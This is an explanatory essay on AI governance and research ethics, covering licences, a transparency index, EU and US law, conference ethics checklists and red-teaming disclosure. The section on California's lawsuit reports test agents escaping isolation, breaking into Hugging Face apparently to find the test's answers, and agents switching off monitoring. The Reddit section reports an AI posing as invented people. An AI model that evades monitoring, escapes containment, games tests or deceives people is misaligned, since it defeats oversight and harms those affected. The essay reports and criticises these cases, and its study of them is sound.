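Twelve of the 30 builders in Klyman's study released the weights of their main models but attached rules on their use. Their policies had about 24 prohibitions on average, compared with 20 for closed builders. One possible reason is that a long list of prohibitions adds little burden for a builder that can't enforce it anyway.

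These licences rely on copyright, and it is also unclear whether copyright protects a model's parameters, since a training program sets them rather than a person. Even if it does, a company that receives the model under such a licence may pass it on without enforcing the rules against the next user, and the original builder may have no contract with that user.

The rules still have some effect, but on the users who need them least. Large companies have lawyers who avoid legal risk, and most people don't want to make anything the rules forbid.

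A builder can still meet some duties after people have downloaded its model. It can document known flaws, accept reports of new ones and correct them in the next version. It can also publish a filter for others to install, and companies that host the model can monitor their customers much as a builder would if it offered the model only through its own service. Neither measure stops a person who already has a copy and wants to misuse it.

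### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much builders tell the public. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators about the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time before discussing their differences.

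| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. Midjourney, an image company, and xAI, which makes Grok, both scored 14. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand details about a model before they build on it, while most people who use a chatbot at home will never ask for a description of its training data.

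Companies were most open about their rules and much less open about what happened afterwards. All 13 published the uses they prohibited, but none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on seven indicators about monitoring after release, covering areas such as misuse incidents and ways for users to give feedback. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their models' safeguards worked.

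The researchers rewrote most of the indicators for 2025, so the averages do not show that openness rose by 21 points and then fell by 18. Nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 came from splitting, merging or changing old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for saying its model could generate text, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

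The group of companies also changed. The nine that returned from 2024 averaged about 49 in 2025, and the four newcomers averaged under 22, which lowered the overall average by more than eight points. Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers relied on public information, but in 2024 companies filled in their own reports and could reveal facts they had never published.

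In 2025, reports that companies prepared themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers prepared. Companies that agree to take part may be more open anyway, but they also know things that outsiders can't find. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024, while the researchers prepared them in 2025, so that change may account for some of the points they lost.

Comparing only the six companies that appear in all three editions removes one of these problems. They averaged about 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, so by the index's measure they had become more open, even though many indicators had become stricter. But all six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, and some of that decline came from disclosing less. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2024 it also explained in some detail how it enforced its use policy, but in the equivalent document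 a year later it disclosed little more than that the model could refuse some requests for images.

Builders have reasons to withhold information about their models. Those facing copyright lawsuits have little incentive to describe their training data, and Google argues that exact figures for computing power could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. These reasons are much weaker for information about what happens after release. A rival would learn very little from the number of users a company banned or the share of those users who won an appeal.

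A high score also doesn't prove good conduct. A company can earn a point by clearly describing a poor monitoring system, while a good system earns nothing if the company doesn't mention it. The index is more useful for showing what outsiders can't check. If a builder publishes no figures on enforcement, the public can't tell whether it enforces its policy strictly or at all.

### What European law requires

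The European Union's AI Act has turned some of these proposals into legal duties. Since 2 August 2025, builders of general-purpose models (roughly the Act's term for foundation models) have had to give technical information to companies that build on the models, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also tell regulators and those companies about any acceptable use policy, though the Act does not require them to enforce it. China's rules require providers of generative AI to act against illegal use, for example by suspending a user's service.

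The European Act also requires builders of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that could spread widely through society, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents.

A Code of Practice, drafted by 13 independent experts, explains one way to comply with the law. One of the experts, Rishi Bommasani, also leads the Transparency Index. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the law's requirements another way. When Wan and colleagues checked in 2025, seven of their 13 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Midjourney, Alibaba, DeepSeek and AI21 Labs had not signed.

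For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine builders up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament, complained that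 the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

The EU has also opened the kind of reporting channels that researchers proposed in 2021. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes one for the public, one for whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on a model and believe its builder has broken the rules. The recruitment agency could use the last of these if a builder had withheld required documentation.

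The Act has so far offered less to the rejected applicant. It treats software that selects job applicants as high-risk, but 高 reports that the EU has postponed the rules for such systems until 2 December 2027. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact. Until the rules apply, she has to rely mainly on older discrimination laws, under which she would normally complain about the employer or the agency rather than the builder.

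### What American states require

Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest builders to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and limit severe risks.

| Law | In force from | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
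| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |

The Illinois audits may matter most in the long run, because an auditor can look inside the company to check whether it kept the promises in its framework. Under the other two laws, outsiders depend largely on the builder's own account.

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A builder with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. New York's fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major product, though a builder may still comply because bad publicity or a court order could cost it far more.

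These laws also leave out most of the harms people report. California's covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A biased hiring filter could reject thousands of women and still fall well outside that definition, because the harm is spread across many separate applications.

### California's case against OpenAI

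California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how courts apply older, more general laws to builders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. The models escaped their isolated environment, then used stolen login details and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

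The state alleges that about 700 agents attacked the site over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the test's answers. The evaluator METR, which investigated separately, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*,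 2026).

The deception claim depends on the gap between what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, OpenAI had not disclosed more than 53 incidents to the public. Some may have been trivial, and the court will have to decide whether leaving them out misled anyone.

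The nuisance claim, by contrast, doesn't require the state to base its case on one injured customer, because a public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares, such as the use of a road or clean air. This could suit AI harms spread thinly over many people. But it also extends the old idea of nuisance a long way, because the damage at Hugging Face seems to have been limited and much of the state's argument concerns what such agents might do in future to hospitals, power supplies or other essential services.

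OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This defence could count against OpenAI, because the attack was easier to foresee if the whole industry knew that agents might escape from tests. But it is harder to say which safeguards were "necessary" if no builder yet knows how to control such agents reliably. The answer may depend on ordinary security measures. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly, tightened their access to the internet and added monitoring, which suggests that these steps were possible, although courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence.

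Responsibility is unusually easy to trace in this case. OpenAI trained the models, designed the test and ran the agents, and no customer or outside user was involved. The models had not been released, so a use policy or a warning to customers could not have helped. A victory for California would therefore offer little guidance on how to divide blame between a builder and a recruitment agency.

Monitoring may also be a weaker safeguard than the state assumes. Boone notes OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A builder that relies on monitoring to meet its duties also has to protect that monitoring from the model.

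The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it is asking the judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order would have to define adequate safeguards, and other builders would then find it difficult to claim they didn't know what was expected.

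## What researchers who use these models owe

OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so the attack happened during research rather than deployment. Bommasani and colleagues distinguished between the two in 2021 and thought research deserved more freedom.

### Where research ends

Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that a model affects people directly only when somebody puts it to use. Researchers often haven't tested their models extensively and may not know how the models fail. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted warning labels on research models that are unfit to deploy, and much stricter testing and auditing of any system that affects people's lives. They would even allow cautious experiments on potentially harmful models trained on questionable data, if science gains from them. The experiments with 4chan text, for example, required training a model on it.

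A student who trains a small model that produces abusive text, studies it and deletes it hurts nobody, and holding her to the standards of a commercial product would stop useful work. But if she uploads the model with the label "for research only", a company can download it and build a chatbot whose users will never see the label. Many models on Hugging Face carry no warning because their risk sections are missing or blank.

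Research datasets spread in the same way. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images and captions in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but people had already trained models on it. The providers of those models had to either retrain them or accept the risk that they would produce illegal images.

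Researchers may do better to ask whether their work can affect people outside the team, and whether the team can still stop it. By that standard, uploading a model's weights calls for nearly as much care as launching a product, however the upload is labeled. An experiment on unsuspecting members of the public calls for the same care, even if the team releases nothing.

Laws on research ethics tend to come late. Decades passed, Bommasani and colleagues point out, between the Tuskegee experiments, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, and the creation of boards to review research on people. Bommasani and colleagues wanted funders and conferences to set standards in the meantime.

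### From impact statements to checklists

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a "broader impact" statement covering good and bad consequences for society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that this did not apply to them.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with a higher share among theory papers (25%) than applications papers (2%). The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on ethical questions. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half had spent less than one.

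NeurIPS gave researchers little reason to do more in their broader impact statements. It set no standard of quality, and its instructions were confusing. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. They read 300 of the statements closely. The most common impact was greater efficiency, which appeared in 30%, compared with 24% for bias and 19% for privacy. Some statements repeated the conference's sample sentence about having no foreseeable consequences for society.

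In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether their paper discusses negative effects on society. Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, made similar changes. Since December 2023, the system that reviews papers for the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has required a section on limitations. Authors also complete the Responsible NLP Checklist, whose 23 questions cover risks, data, experiments, human participants and the use of AI assistants.

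Reviewers at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, can now flag a paper for ethical concerns. Computer security conferences have introduced their own ethics policies and committees, but their requirements still differ, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). Researchers may therefore have to meet different requirements when they submit to another conference.

### What authors write now

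Requiring a limitations section gets researchers to write one. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) studied 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and its sister conference EMNLP. Fewer than 10% of papers had the section before the rule required it, about 98% had one as soon as the rule took effect, and all of them did at EMNLP 2025. The typical section stayed at around 140 words, but the average number of different limitations in it rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025.

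Most of these limitations concern the strength of the evidence rather than people who might be hurt. By 2025 more than 65% of papers admitted to a narrow scope, such as having tested only one model. That helps other scientists, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether the system is safe for its patients. Authors also tend to soften what they admit. When they followed a limitation with a different kind of remark, that remark was a promise of future work 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the order had been random. In 90 papers from 2025, authors never stated a limitation outright and mentioned only things such as future plans.

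EMNLP 2025 also published its authors' completed checklists. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 3,214 of them and concluded that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. "Dismissed" may be too strong, because the checklist question is whether the paper discusses risks, and a paper on faster grammar checking may have few to discuss.

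The form's design probably contributes to the problem, because authors who answer "no" have to explain themselves, while those who choose "not applicable" do not. Jinnath and Zhao counted only 223 "no" answers about risks among the 1,809 papers in the main part of the conference, which suggests that most of the others who didn't answer "yes" chose "not applicable". When authors did answer "no" to a question, 45% of their explanations were blank or no longer than ten words. In 281 of the main-conference checklists, the answers contradicted each other. For example, an author might deny having used or created any data, code or models, and then claim to have documented them.

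*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that few authors wrote ethics statements and that many of those who did avoided the ethical questions. It recommends that conferences show authors good examples and collect the statements when authors register their abstracts.

### Whether raising a risk changes the research

A statement's brevity would matter less if thinking about risks led researchers to change their work. This can be studied at ICLR, which publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. Reviewers there flagged 107 papers for ethical concerns in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compares 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn with their later public versions.

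| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that they could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors in the last group had made changes such as removing names from their data, asking participants for consent or adding safety tests. Some may have planned these changes anyway. The study also misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may underestimate the effect. Some flags may have been mistaken.

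Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the next conference's reviewers might never hear of it. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose ethical concerns from earlier reviews when they resubmit a paper.

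Another difficulty is that by the time anyone reviews a paper, the researchers have usually collected the data and finished most of the experiments, so changing the method means starting again. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier. Applicants to a large AI grant programme at the university describe their project's risks and how they will reduce them, and they can't receive the money until they complete a panel review.

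Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who designed the process, reported on its first 41 proposals. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, which people to consult, harmful uses of the results, and who was represented in the data. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

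That 58% isn't comparable with the 17% at ICLR, because it comes from researchers' own accounts rather than a comparison of documents. Researchers may also speak kindly of a panel that controls their funding. Still, changing a plan takes much less work than repeating an experiment. The panel's main weakness is that it doesn't cover people who don't need a Stanford grant, such as researchers in a company laboratory or a student with a laptop.

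### An ethics statement for a hate-speech tool

Suppose a university team fine-tunes an open language model to write calm replies to hate speech. The team's first draft of an ethics statement reads: "Our work could make online spaces safer. Like all language models, ours may contain biases, and malicious actors could misuse it. We encourage responsible use."

Every sentence is true, but the last two would fit almost any paper about a language model. The team could cite *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* on inherited flaws without having looked for those flaws in its own model. A more useful statement might contain the following (the test results are invented for this example).

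| Subject | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Inherited flaws | The original model learned from web text and handles African-American English poorly |
| Intended use | Drafting replies for human moderators of English-language forums, who decide whether to post them |
| Tests | The tool treated 4% of harmless posts in White-Aligned English as hateful, and 11% of those in African-American English |
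| Likely misuse | The training data pairs hateful posts with replies, so anyone could reverse the pairs and train a model to write the hateful posts |
| Who could be hurt | People it wrongly accuses, targets of abuse who see a slur repeated in a reply, and the people who labelled the data |

The tool would draft 1,100 undeserved rebukes a day on a forum with 10,000 harmless daily posts in African-American English. The team might therefore delay release until it has narrowed the gap, and share the paired data only with researchers who apply for it. It should also admit what it doesn't know, such as whether polite replies reduce hate speech or just give the people who post it more attention.

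The people who label the data need protection as well. If a team employs 12 readers and has three of them read each of 20,000 hateful posts, each reader will see 5,000 posts on average. The ACL checklist includes questions on whether authors reported the instructions they gave, including any warnings of risk, along with pay, consent and approval by an ethics board, but none on how the readers coped. The team could limit the number of posts per day, pay for breaks and let people stop at any time without losing what they have earned. Having a classifier screen the posts first would spare the readers some of the abuse, but then no one would check the posts it wrongly screened out.

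### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. On 26 April 2025, its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI accounts to argue with the forum's members. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments in four months.

eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers did not ask Reddit, the moderators or the users for permission, and that they had the AI work out personal details about some users to tailor its replies. The AI also posed as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The instructions to the AI falsely stated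 that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", iAfrica reported, presumably to make the AI less likely to refuse.

Users of the forum can mark a comment as having changed their view. The Decoder reports that the personalised comments earned this mark 18% of the time. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that an AI was writing them. The researchers never published the results, so other scientists can't properly check these figures.

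The researchers said they had ethical approval. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider project, on using AI to reduce political polarisation, the previous year. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee warned this particular experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. The moderators said the researchers had changed their approach during the study without consulting the committee again, MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported.

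Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The university promised an investigation and a stricter review process that would include coordinating with online communities before such studies. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, from a group that defends independent research on technology, wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that "there is no question" the experiment was unethical.

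The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They faced a real scientific problem, because people who consent to a persuasion study know they are in one, unlike the targets of a propaganda campaign. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving anyone who hadn't consented. This only partly solves the problem, because a copy can't show whether the person who wrote the original post would have changed their mind.

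But the researchers had options besides a downloaded copy and secret manipulation. They could have asked the moderators to announce that some comments over the coming months would come from an AI, let people opt out, and told participants afterwards which comments those were. Users would have been more suspicious, making the results somewhat less realistic. The researchers also didn't need a false story of rape to test whether an AI argues well. A survivor might have answered that story with their own, believing they were talking to somebody who understood.

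### Publishing findings that attackers could use

Other researchers test models for weaknesses so that builders can fix them, but publishing a weakness also informs attackers. In computer security, researchers usually tell a product's maker first, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. According to a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

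Lent and colleagues looked for coordinated disclosure in 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against language models and defences against them. None reported it, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all. Many of the papers dealt with older models such as BERT or with small models that the researchers had trained themselves, which makes the lack of disclosure less alarming. But papers that tested newer commercial models did not report it either.

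Even researchers who are willing to report a model's flaws run into difficulties. Fixing a model may require expensive retraining, whereas a software company can often repair a flaw by changing a few lines of code. An open model may no longer have anyone maintaining it, and a team that tests 30 models may need to contact 30 organisations. Lent and colleagues recommend giving builders 60 to 90 days' notice where possible, making an honest attempt to warn whoever provides an open model, and explaining the decision in the paper.

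They also want researchers to publish working code when appropriate, because defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild an attack from a description. About 36% of the papers came without usable code. This advice makes most sense when a fix exists. If the only remedy is to retrain the model, releasing the attack code mainly helps people who couldn't have written it themselves. Researchers could instead describe the weakness publicly and share the code privately with defenders.

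Careful design can avoid some of these choices. One team studying how to extract private data from a model planted invented personal details in the training text and tried to recover those, so it exposed nobody's real information. English appeared in 97% of the papers, but attackers can get around a model's safeguards by using less common languages. Testing models in those languages would protect everyone, though Lent and colleagues warn against using a small community's language as a testing tool without consulting its speakers.

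### Closed models and protection for testers

Researchers who test a closed model depend on a company that can change or withdraw it at any time. The studies of limitations sections and checklists have the same problem. Thaeprasit and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify their text, and Jinnath and Zhao used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to read the forms. If the companies retire those models, nobody will be able to repeat the work exactly, but others can still check the results because both teams compared samples with human judgments and released their data. Anyone who audits a chatbot can similarly record the model's version and the date, and save every answer.

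The company can also block the researcher's access. Testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech means asking for hate speech, which most acceptable use policies forbid. The company's software may not distinguish the researcher from an abuser and may close the account halfway through the study. The threat of a lawsuit could deter the researcher from starting.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks builders for two commitments to testers who act in good faith and in the public interest. A legal safe harbour would protect them from some liability, and a technical one would protect their accounts from closure. The company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

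Since 2022, US Justice Department guidelines have advised prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. But Lent and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this exemption was not written into law, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Some builders, including Anthropic, have begun to invite outside evaluators, but evaluators who need an invitation are in a weaker position than they would be if they had a right to test.

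An attacker could claim to be doing research, so the proposed legal safe harbour covers only people who follow established practices for disclosing flaws. None of the 80 papers that Lent and colleagues examined reported following these practices, and researchers who want this protection would have to adopt them.
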